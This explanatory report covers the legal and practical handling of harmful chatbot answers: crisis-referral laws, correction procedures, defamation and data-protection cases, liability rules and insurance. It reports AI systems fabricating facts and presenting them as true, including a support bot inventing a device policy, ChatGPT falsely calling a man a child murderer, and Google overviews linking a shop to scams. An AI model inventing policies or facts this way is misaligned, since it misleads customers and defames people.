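California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to *companion chatbots*, which hold human-like conversations that can meet a user's social needs. The operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. From July 2027, it must also report each year how many referrals it made. Someone injured by a breach can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per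 violation, whichever is more.

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day from operators that don't. Utah offers suppliers of mental health chatbots a legal defence if they follow certain safety practices.

California and New York have chosen the action that does the least harm when the alarm is false. Neither law makes the operator tell the police or a relative, so a company can comply with a sensitive detector and an automatic message. The laws also don't set a minimum share of crises that the detector has to catch. California's annual count, like OpenAI's 200 police reports, could mislead because a high number might mean good detection, many users in distress or a detector that flags everyone.

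SB 243 exempts chatbots used only for customer service, but passengers in distress may still write to an airline's assistant. The airline can prepare a fixed text that gives the local crisis line and offers to connect the passenger with a member of staff. It should test that this text appears even when its topic classifier has marked the message as unrelated to flights.

### How well chatbots recognise a crisis

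In October 2025, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader rated 91% of its replies as meeting the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. In a separate comparison, clinicians judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o.

OpenAI chose hard conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%. But the grader applied OpenAI's own rules, and clinicians don't always agree on what good practice is. When they rated the same replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

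An outside test a year later was much less favourable. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made. But the institute's director told NPR, in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), that the replies in crisis situations had become shorter and better in substance.

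The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked teenage accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI objected that linking takes several hours to activate and that the testers had not waited long enough. The institute replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still triggered no alerts.

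An alert system that waits for a pattern over weeks would raise fewer false alarms, since a pattern is better evidence than one message. But if OpenAI built it that way, it sends no alert when a teenager writes plainly about suicide on the first day, and a parent who has switched on alerts will probably take the silence as a good sign. Some teenagers get no such protection at all. When the testers registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13, none of the accounts switched to the teenage version, even after many days.

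Even a chatbot that recognised every crisis would help only if people acted on its reply. Van Rootselaar and Raine both reportedly received many suggestions to seek help, but the lawsuits over their cases cannot show how often a referral works, because people who took the advice and recovered do not appear in lawsuits.

Better evidence comes from a trial that Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock published in 2019, before modern chatbots. It took place on Koko, an online peer-support service whose software detected users in crisis. Some users received the usual list of crisis services. Others also went through a short automated exchange about what might stop them from contacting one, such as fear of the consequences. The second group was 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service. The result relies on self-reports and does not show whether fewer users came to harm. It suggests that a deployer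 should ask what is holding the user back instead of repeating the same telephone number.

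## Correcting answers that have already gone out

Every measure described so far lets some wrong answers through. The deployer can then correct the answer for future users, tell the people who received the error and pay for their losses. A deployer may stop after the correction, as Air Canada did when it noted the chatbot's mistake for an update and offered Moffatt only a coupon.

### The steps of a correction

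Suppose that from 1 March the hypothetical airline requires passengers to apply for a bereavement refund before they travel. Nobody removes the old page from the assistant's documents, so the assistant keeps telling people that they can apply afterwards. After 30 days, a passenger complains.

The airline's options now depend on its log. For each answer, the log should record the question, the exact reply, the passages the system retrieved, the version of each document, the version of the model and its instructions, and any warning shown on the screen. The airline has to save the reply because asking the assistant again may produce a different one.

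A "report this answer" button can automatically attach the logged conversation to a complaint. Complaints also arrive by email, phone and lawyers' letters, and some come from people who never used the assistant but learned what it wrote about them. Staff should pass all of these to whoever can check the log, without asking the person to submit the complaint again elsewhere.

Staff confirm the error by comparing the logged reply with the rule in force on the day of the reply. If they need more time, they can temporarily replace the assistant's answers on that subject with a fixed text.

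The airline then looks for everyone else who got the same answer. Suppose the log shows the assistant used the old page in 1,200 replies, 400 of which stated the old rule. Staff can read all 1,200 in a few days. If the log didn't record sources, the airline would have to search 100,000 conversations by meaning. A search program that caught 95% of the 400 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would give staff 1,376 conversations to read and still miss 20 of the 400.

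The deployer can e-mail a correction to passengers who were logged in or gave a booking number, but not to anonymous ones. When a wrong answer could cost an anonymous passenger a lot of money, the assistant could offer to take an e-mail address so that the deployer can send any correction. Everyone else has to rely on notices in the chat window and on the policy page.

Suppose 100 of the 400 booked because of the wrong answer and stand to lose $600 each, or $60,000 in all. If 40 of them have not yet travelled when the e-mail arrives, they can still apply in time and avoid $24,000 of that loss. The other 60 have already lost $36,000. Compensating them would shift their loss to the airline, so only the early message reduces the total. Compensation still matters because it puts the cost on the company that can prevent the next error.

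Finally, the airline removes the old page, finds out why nobody did so on 1 March, and tests whether the wrong answer still appears.

### Whether people take in a correction

People often keep using information after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one stated that the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, even when they remembered the correction. They did this less when the correction also gave another cause, such as arson.

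Walter and Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies of corrections to false information, with 6,527 participants, in a 2020 meta-analysis. The false information still had an effect after it was corrected, but the effect was small on average (r = −0.05). Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false information, and worse after a delay, after the falsehood had been repeated several times, or when people had heard it from a source they found credible.

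The airline should promptly send a correction in its own name that states the right rule as well as withdrawing the wrong one, for example, "You must apply before you fly. Here is the form." If an assistant repeats its error when challenged, as the Hangzhou chatbot did, the later correction will probably be less effective.

These studies mostly used news stories and invented events. A passenger with $600 at stake has more reason to pay attention to a correction than a participant reading about a warehouse. Someone who has read a false story about a stranger has much less reason to, so corrections may be least effective at helping the people an answer defames.

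### Why it is hard to confirm a repair

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so one question can produce several answers. A deployer can turn off most of this randomness, but the answer will still depend on the wording, the earlier messages, the passages the search finds and the model version. Riehl and Walters encountered this variation when they tried to reproduce ChatGPT's false summary.

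If an error appears in 5% of runs, a staff member who repeats the question once has a 95% chance of not seeing it. They would need to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A deployer that dismisses complaints because it can't reproduce the error will therefore dismiss many that are true.

If the airline runs the question about 300 times after the repair and never sees the error, it can be 95% confident that the error now appears less than 1% of the time. If 10,000 people a year ask the question, that could still mean up to 100 wrong answers. The result applies only to the kinds of question tested, so the airline should vary the wording, language and conversation length across the 300 runs. It should keep these questions and run them again whenever it changes the model or the documents, because either change can bring the error back.

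### Four ways to stop an error

The right repair depends on where the error comes from. The speeds in the table are rough.

| Repair | Speed | What it reaches | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the source document | Minutes to hours | Answers based on that document, but not what the model invents | A mistake in the edit spreads to every answer |
| Filter the output | Hours | Replies that resemble the known error | Misses new wordings and blocks some true statements |
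| Block a name | Minutes to hours | Every reply containing the name | Removes true information, also about other people with that name |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or longer | Potentially every wording | Can cause new errors, and a deployer using another company's model often cannot do it |

Editing the document is clearly the best fix for the airline's refund rule. When the documents are correct but the model combines them wrongly, editing doesn't help, and the deployer needs a filter or a second model that checks each claim against its source. Filters have trouble with denials. A filter that blocks any reply linking a shop to a scam may also block the sentence "This shop has nothing to do with the scam."

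Blocking a person's name is a quick but crude way to stop a false answer from being repeated. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating the claim, but it also stopped people from using ChatGPT to learn that Hood had actually helped expose the bribery.

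A deployer can combine these repairs, for example by blocking the error within an hour, fixing the source or the check the same week, and removing the block once the tests pass. Retraining takes too long to help people who need a correct answer soon, such as a passenger flying the next day.

### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025 some users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that switching between computers logged them out. One wrote to customer support, where an AI system called "Sam" replied that a subscription covered only one device, as a security feature. Cursor had no such policy. The user posted the reply on Reddit, where other customers said they were cancelling.

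Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, answered publicly that customers could use Cursor on several machines and that an AI support bot had given a wrong reply. He apologised, said the company had refunded the user, and traced the logouts to a change in how Cursor secured its sessions. The company also began to label AI replies in its support e-mails.

This correction was fast and dealt with both the logouts and the false explanation for them. But Truell's posts could not reach a customer who had received a similar e-mail, believed it and left. Since the bot worked by e-mail, the company had the address of everyone the bot had answered and could have written to them all. A label also does not stop the bot from inventing another policy. It works like the general warnings discussed earlier, though it does end the impression that Sam is a person.

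Cursor had a strong motive to correct its false answer quickly, because the answer made its product look worse and drove away paying customers. The airline's false answer about refunds instead brings in bookings and leaves most of the loss with passengers. Cursor's speed is therefore weak evidence of how quickly other deployers will correct their errors.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

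Google handled a complaint much more slowly in a case that the regional court in Munich decided on 28 May 2026. Two related publishing companies, one of which runs an online shop, sued over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam) when anyone typed the shop's name. On 20 January, the overview for that search began with a yes and described the shop as known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions they had not knowingly taken out. A search on 26 January produced a similar text.

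The overviews had mixed up the publishers with other companies and cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyer sent Google a warning letter on 2 February, with a copy by e-mail. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and pointed to a web form. The publishers resubmitted the complaint through the form, but they say a search on 10 February still produced a text similar in its main points. On 24 February, 22 days after the letter, Google asked for more information. At some point the overviews changed, and the new ones included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company "mentioned in a similar context". The warning is accurate, but it still puts the shop's name next to the other company's.

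Google argued that it was only passing on what other websites contained. German courts had long treated search engines as indirect interferers, which must act only once someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated the overviews as Google's own statements and held Google directly responsible. Its main reasons were that the overviews answered the question with their own wording and structure, that they contained claims found in none of the linked pages, and that only Google could influence the system and its algorithms.

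Google therefore could not rely on the *notice-and-takedown* rule, under which a company escapes liability for other people's content if it removes that content promptly after a complaint. The court also pointed out that the publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false claim that took some work to disprove.

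The court considered whether Google had to check an overview only after someone complained. It did not need to decide this, because the publishers had complained by e-mail and through the form, and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources. Anyone who opened the cited article would have seen within minutes that it was about somebody else.

The judgment is less convincing on how well Google could check overviews in advance. The court held that Google could compare them with the underlying pages, automatically if necessary. Such checks exist, but they miss some errors and block some correct answers, and the court did not ask how many. Google weakened its own case by arguing at the hearing, without evidence, that liability would make AI in search engines impossible.

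The court also rejected Google's argument that there was no longer any risk of repetition because the machine-learning system had been revised and the texts were gone. Under German law, a company that has violated someone's rights can normally end that risk only by signing a binding undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeats the violation. Google had not signed one, and by its own account nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the statements again.

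Because AI answers vary, a deployer that signs is promising something it cannot fully control. If it refuses, it may face an injunction like Google's, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts impose such fines only on companies that are at fault, so a deployer with a log of its repair and several hundred tests without the error would be much better placed than one that only noticed the text had changed.

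Google argued that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. In paragraph 43, the court answered that being able to check does not excuse a false statement, and added that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. A menu beside the overview opened a box with more information about the source, but the court had no prominent warning to assess, and its reasoning leaves open how much one would have helped. Some press reports went further than the judgment and described it as a rejection of disclaimers.

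The court refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency, because it was not damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers had not proved it false. Google did have to prove the more damaging factual claims, and negative customer reviews were not enough to do so. A deployer that investigates a complaint should therefore look for evidence that the statement is true, not just for a website that says something similar.

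The ruling is preliminary, comes from a court of first instance, and awards no damages. Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No appeal ruling has been reported so far.

Other German courts have been willing to hold operators responsible. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as converging with the one from Munich. The Frankfurt decision only partly supports this. According to PPC Land (2026), the Frankfurt court accepted liability for a false overview in principle but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, but it rests on unfair-competition law, so a ruling from that court may not settle Google's liability for damaging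 people's reputations.

### Data-protection complaints

The Munich publishers could not use the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it protects only human beings. It looks better suited to individuals. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and Article 16 gives people a right to have errors corrected. Under Article 19, a company that corrects personal data must also tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Read literally, "everyone" could include users who received a false statement about somebody else.

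The privacy organisation noyb has tested these rights against OpenAI. Its first complaint, described in noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date and could only block data on certain prompts. This is a poor substitute for a correction for someone in public life, because the block hides everything.

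The second, far more serious complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to fine OpenAI and make it delete the output and adjust its model.

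By then ChatGPT had begun searching the internet when users asked about a person, and it no longer told the story, as OpenAI pointed out to Euronews (2025). According to noyb, this is not enough, because the false data may remain inside the model, the GDPR applies to data a company holds as well as data it shows, and only retraining could assure Holmen that the story was gone. The group also argues that a notice saying "ChatGPT can make mistakes" cannot remove a duty to be accurate.

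The argument about disclaimers is strong because the duty applies whether or not anyone believes the statement. The argument about stored data is weaker. Jansen explains in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a model which invents a fact is generating new content, not reproducing an error from its training data. OpenAI may therefore have no false record to delete. This does little to help Holmen, because a model without a stored falsehood can still invent a new one.

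It is also disputed whether an invented statement counts as personal data. According to Jansen, that depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen surely appears factual, because it includes his full name and real details of his family.

The GDPR has so far been a slow way to get a correction. Ireland's regulator had taken over the Holmen complaint by June 2025, according to noyb's case log (2025). It was still handling the case when Jansen wrote in October 2026, almost 19 months after the filing. By contrast, the Munich publishers got their injunction less than four months after their lawyer's first letter.

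OpenAI has introduced a form that people can use to ask it to remove their personal data. In *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*, The Decoder expects the form to limit the damage without solving the problem. The form gives people a way to complain, but those who want false information corrected need more than removal.

### Whether a repair counts as an admission

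A company may hesitate to repair its system if a claimant can later present the repair as proof that the old version was faulty. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence reduces this worry by barring claimants from using later repairs and other safeguards to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Claimants can still use such evidence to show who controlled the system if the defendant disputes it.

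Rule 407's protection is narrower than it looks for a deployer whose system makes the same mistake with many people. Suppose an airline's assistant misleads one passenger on 1 March, the airline installs a filter on 10 March, and the assistant still gives another passenger the same answer on 20 March. The rule keeps the filter out of the first passenger's case. It does not apply in the second passenger's case, because the airline installed the filter before that injury, so the second passenger can cite the filter as evidence that the airline knew of the problem.

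The rule does not cover everything that accompanies a repair. It protects measures, not statements, so it does not cover an e-mail admitting to "misleading words", like the one Air Canada's representative sent Moffatt. Many American courts also treat an internal investigation as separate from the repair that follows it. Rule 408 protects offers to settle a disputed claim, but probably not a message to 400 passengers who have not complained. State courts have their own versions of the rule on repairs. California's does not exclude evidence of later repairs in strict product liability cases, which matters because many suits against AI companies are in California.

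Even so, leaving an error in place is usually riskier than correcting it. Each new person who receives an answer the company knows is false has a better claim than the last, because the company can no longer say it was unaware.

### Hospitals that disclose errors and offer compensation

Lawyers have often feared that telling people about an error invites them to sue. Hospitals have tested this. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began investigating harm to patients, telling them what had gone wrong and offering compensation when its care had fallen short. It continued to defend care it considered reasonable.

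Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims before and after the change, over the years 1995 to 2007.

| Monthly average per 100,000 patient encounters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |

The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years, and the average monthly cost of liability fell by 59%. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were declining across Michigan in its later years, so it cannot show how much of these falls the programme caused. The Michigan health system was also unusual in employing its doctors and insuring itself, so it could make offers without negotiating with anyone else.

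Patient compensation fell by 59% too. Fewer patients may have been harmed, or those who were harmed may have received less. Kachalia and colleagues did not measure patients' losses, so their results do not establish whether harm fell along with liability.

In a later, better-designed study, Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared Massachusetts hospitals that introduced such programmes with similar hospitals that did not. Some of the programme hospitals had better trends in new claims and legal defence costs, while other outcomes did not change significantly. Liability trends did not worsen at any of them. In an earlier evaluation of the Massachusetts programme, Mello and colleagues (2017) found that 91% of the events it handled did not qualify for compensation and only 5% led to a claim or lawsuit. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that a hospital can be open about its errors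 without paying more, but much weaker evidence that it will save as much as Michigan did.

Apologies alone may not have the same effect. Many American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found that these laws did not reduce malpractice risk, and that doctors who do not perform surgery were more likely to face a lawsuit after their state passed one. This may be because an apology can alert a patient to an error they would otherwise have missed.

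The hospital evidence is hard to apply to AI answers, mainly because a deployer may save money by keeping quiet about errors. Injured patients often know that something went wrong, and lawsuits over serious injuries are so expensive that avoiding a few can fund many compensation offers. A passenger who misses a refund may never learn that the assistant was wrong, and few people sue over $600. If the airline in the example keeps quiet and 2% of the 100 misled passengers claim, it pays $1,200. If it writes to all of them and compensates the 60 who have already travelled, it pays $36,000.

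Writing to the passengers would therefore cost this airline $34,800 more than staying silent, unless silence carries some other risk. Suppose a regulator that discovered the silence would fine the airline $500,000, and that prompt correction would avoid the fine. Writing to the passengers is then cheaper if the chance of discovery is above about 7%.

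## Passing the cost on through contracts, insurance and statutory defences

A deployer that has to pay compensation may be able to recover the money from the developer under their contract, or from an insurer. A legislature can also give deployers a *statutory defence*, which defeats certain claims if the deployer meets the law's conditions.

Suppose a wrong answer makes the hypothetical airline liable for a $100,000 loss. The developer's contract with the airline caps the developer's payment at $12,000. The airline's insurance has a $25,000 *deductible*, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays.

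| | Airline pays | Developer pays | Insurer pays | Injured person bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline has no way to pass on the cost | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Developer pays up to its cap | $88,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Insurer pays above the deductible | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | $0 |
| Statutory defence defeats the claim | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

The total loss is the same in every row. Passing on the cost reduces harm only if it gives somebody a reason to prevent errors, for example because the insurer demands tests or the defence requires safeguards.

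### What developers promise business customers

An *indemnity* is a promise in a contract to cover the cost of claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) both include one for business customers, but it covers only claims that the service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property, such as a copyright. The table compares Anthropic's terms with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement.

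| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | No warranty | No warranty |
| Who must check the answers | The customer, which must also warn its users | The customer |
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Those related to data it supplied, to what it or its users typed in, or to forbidden uses | Those related to its own applications or content, or to use that breaks the contract |
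| Cap on other liability | Fees for the past 12 months | Fees for the past 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

These indemnities protect the developer when an answer is wrong. If a passenger sued OpenAI over the airline's assistant, the airline would have to cover OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, because the assistant is the airline's application. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but it would probably apply if the error came from an outdated refund page the airline had supplied. Neither contract caps what a party owes under an indemnity, so the airline could owe the developer far more than it could recover from the developer.

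Suppose the airline pays the developer one cent per question, or $12,000 a year. A faulty model update then misstates the refund rule to 60 passengers, and the airline pays them $600 each, or $36,000 in total. The airline could recover at most $12,000 from the developer, and probably nothing, because the developer never promised accurate answers. Courts enforce such limits between businesses much more readily than exclusion clauses against consumers.

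Developers also attach conditions to the protection they do offer. OpenAI's indemnity for output does not apply if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". A deployer can lose its protection because of what a user did. It could also lose it by switching off a filter to reduce over-refusal, if that filter counts as relevant. The condition gives deployers a reason to keep safeguards on, but the indemnity covers only intellectual property disputes.

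A large deployer might negotiate better terms, such as an indemnity for wrong answers on condition that the deployer keeps the filters on and sends questions to staff when a wrong answer would be costly. This would give the developer a financial reason to improve the model and the deployer a financial reason to use it carefully. A small deployer that accepts the standard terms online has little chance of getting such an indemnity.

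Anthropic requires customers to tell users that factual claims in the output "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". A deployer that leaves this warning out breaks its contract, so users will keep seeing such notices even though general warnings had weak and mixed effects in the experiments described earlier.

Consumers who use AI agents may find that nobody will cover the losses an agent causes. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for the transactions its agents carry out for them. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. If an agent misreads an invoice and pays $600 too much, the bank can refer the customer to its warning and the developer can refer them to its terms, though consumer law may override both.

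### Insurance for wrong answers

Ordinary business insurance covers only some of the claims a wrong answer can cause. A *general liability* policy usually pays for bodily injury, damage to physical property and defamation, but would not normally cover a purely financial loss like Moffatt's. *Professional liability* insurance pays for financial losses caused by mistakes in a service, and may cover a chatbot's mistakes if the policy's wording is broad enough.

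Some insurers have begun to withdraw this cover. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. One removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI, while a narrower one mainly removes cover for defamation. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a far broader AI exclusion for professional liability and some other policies. A deployer whose policies contain both kinds of exclusion might have to bear the full cost of a defamatory answer and a false refund promise. Insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, so a deployer needs to check its policies at every renewal.

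Specialist insurers fill part of the gap. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected. Suppose the airline's assistant gets 5% of questions wrong when the insurer assesses it. If a model update raises that to 15%, the policy should cover the resulting claims. If the rate stays at 5%, a misled passenger loses just as much, but the airline may have to pay for the errors itself because the insurer expected them.

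The deployer needs test results from before and after the change, and logs of the system's answers, to show that performance has fallen. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, links insurance to audits under its own standard, which includes tests for invented answers and records of the system's activity. An insurer also has good reason to ask which questions go to staff, since a person who checks every large refund can prevent the most expensive claims. The deployer must answer these questions truthfully. If it says that 16 people handle its handovers but employs only eight, the insurer may be entitled to refuse payment.

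Insurance can also make it harder to correct errors. Liability policies commonly forbid policyholders to admit fault or promise payment without the insurer's consent. If an airline discovers that it misled 400 passengers and e-mails them an apology and an offer of compensation, it could lose its cover for those claims. If it waits two weeks for consent, some passengers will travel and lose their chance of a refund. The airline should therefore agree with its insurer in advance on the wording of a correction and a sum that staff may pay without asking.

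Insurance rewards a safer system only if the premium depends on how safe the system is. The hypothetical airline pays $6,000 a month in claims, or $72,000 a year. Suppose that better source documents would cost $30,000 a year and halve the claims. An uninsured airline would save $36,000 a year in claims, $6,000 more than the documents cost. A fully insured airline would save nothing on claims, so it would have a financial reason to improve its documents only if the insurer cut its premium by more than $30,000 a year.

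Even a premium that closely tracked claims could reward the wrong measure. In the earlier example, the exclusion clause and the better documents both halved the airline's claims, so an insurer that looked only at claims would give the same discount for either, even though the documents left customers far better off. To reward safety, an insurer would have to base its price on the share of wrong answers and what they cost users. Insurers have only a few years of chatbot claims to learn from, so they may rely more on the deployer's revenue and industry.

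Deductibles leave some of the incentive in place. With a deductible of $1,000 per claim, the airline would pay every $600 refund claim itself, and the insurer would pay only for rare, expensive mistakes. Policies also often exclude regulators' fines, which companies cannot insure against under some legal systems.

### Utah's defence for mental health chatbots

Utah's defence for suppliers of mental health chatbots took effect on 7 May 2025. As Epstein Becker Green explain, it covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold therapist-like conversations, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can help treat or manage a mental health condition. It does not cover tools that only give scripted exercises or connect people with a human therapist.

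According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118*, the supplier has to prove four things:

1. It wrote a policy that states the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limitations, and put that policy into practice.
2. It kept records of the underlying models, the training data, its handling of users' data, its compliance with health privacy rules and its efforts to keep the chatbot accurate, fair and safe.
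3. It filed the policy with the state.
4. It was following every requirement of the policy at the time of the alleged violation.

(Epstein Becker Green name the Division of Consumer Protection as the agency that receives the policy. The section itself refers only to "the division", which in that part of Utah's code normally means the Division of Professional Licensing, so a supplier should check before filing.)

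The policy must describe how the supplier involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot. It must also provide for tests before launch and regularly afterwards, a way for users to report harmful conversations, and a protocol for responding in real time when someone is at acute risk of physical harm. The supplier must arrange regular, objective reviews of safety and accuracy, which may be internal.

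The tests have to ensure that the chatbot's output is no riskier for a user than therapy with a licensed therapist. If therapy seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a supplier would need about 3,000 test users with no such case to be 95% confident that its chatbot was no worse. But the section does not require the state to approve the policy or check whether the tests were large enough. The supplier does not have to publish the policy either, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*, so outsiders may be unable to check it.

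Under the fourth condition, a supplier that ignores its own procedures loses the defence, but this also gives the supplier a reason to promise little. If the policy promises that a person will answer every suicidal message within two minutes, one reply after three minutes could defeat the defence. A promise of a "prompt response" is much easier to keep but much less useful to a user in danger.

The defence applies only to actions under the two provisions of Utah's licensing law on unlawful and unprofessional conduct. It could help a supplier accused of practising therapy without a licence, in a case like Pennsylvania's against Character Technologies, but not one sued by parents for negligence or a design defect after their child's death. It also does not protect a supplier that breaks the chatbot law's own rules on privacy, advertising and disclosure, which carry fines of up to $2,500 per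 violation.

Gluck's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* describes a safe harbour in Utah's general AI law that is much easier to qualify for. A business qualifies if its system clearly discloses that it is AI, either at the start of an interaction or throughout it. A single sentence on the screen can therefore be enough to protect the business against penalties for failing to disclose.

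### Whether such defences help users

The best argument for a defence like Utah's is that it gives companies certainty. Nobody knows exactly when a chatbot's reply becomes unlicensed therapy, so a careful company may avoid mental health altogether, leaving only careless ones to offer the service. Because the defence lists its conditions, a company knows before launch what it has to do, and people who cannot afford a therapist may get a better service. The defence also gives the company a reason to pay for therapists and tests that its competitors might skip.

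Critics of legal immunity answer that it removes a reason to take care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a different bill, adds that immunity makes injured people bear losses they are not responsible for. This objection hardly applies to Utah's defence, which does not affect injury claims. A stronger objection to Utah's defence is that it can reward paperwork, because the state does not have to check whether the filed procedures make the chatbot safer.

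A broader defence would raise both problems. California's SB 813, a bill pending in 2025, proposed a rebuttable presumption against liability for harm caused by AI systems that a private organisation had certified. How well such a law worked would depend heavily on how strictly these organisations tested the systems, and they might compete for customers by being lenient.

The airline example shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose a law freed the airline from all claims over wrong answers if it corrected its sources and turned half of its wrong answers into right ones. Its customers would be $142,500 a month better off as a group, although those who received the remaining 2,500 wrong answers would get no compensation. If the law only required the airline to file a policy, and the airline changed nothing else, its customers would be $15,000 a month worse off, compared with $9,000 without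 the defence.

A legislature could keep most of the benefit by letting good practice protect a deployer from fines and punitive damages but not from claims for actual losses. Deployers would still have a reason to adopt the safeguards, and people harmed by the remaining errors could still recover their losses.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, rules out one defence. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system autonomously caused the harm. Baker Botts point out that this wording covers companies that deploy AI as well as those that build it.

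The Senate committee knew of no defendant that had won with this argument. It cited Air Canada as one that had tried, although that was Rivers's reading of the airline's position. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts might interpret the bill as banning all evidence about an AI system. The enacted law expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

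An airline sued in California therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its chatbot acted on its own. It can still argue that it tested the chatbot carefully, that the passenger would have bought the ticket anyway, or that the developer's faulty update was partly to blame. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, wrote that the bill would not make a claimant's case easier to prove.

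Courts may find it hard to separate the forbidden argument that the system acted by itself from the permitted argument that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Even the permitted argument is weak for false answers, because a deployer that accepts Anthropic's terms acknowledges that the output may be false.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone much further by making companies liable for some injuries even if they took care. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

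The new Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. But according to its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the text, information is not a product. A chatbot's answer is information that software generates, so courts will have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a defect in the software.

Defendants will probably cite a 2021 ruling on the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The better argument seems to be that a chatbot is different, because producing answers is what the software does. An e-reader that displays a dangerous recipe is working properly, but a medical assistant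 that recommends a lethal dose is not. This argument is stronger still because, under the recitals, a manufacturer should stay liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

A deployer can count as a manufacturer if it puts its own name or trademark on the product. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts its brand on an assistant built on another company's model, and the assistant tells a customer to take a dangerous dose. If a court finds the assistant defective, the customer can claim the full loss from the chain. The model's developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the chain's design or instructions caused the defect.

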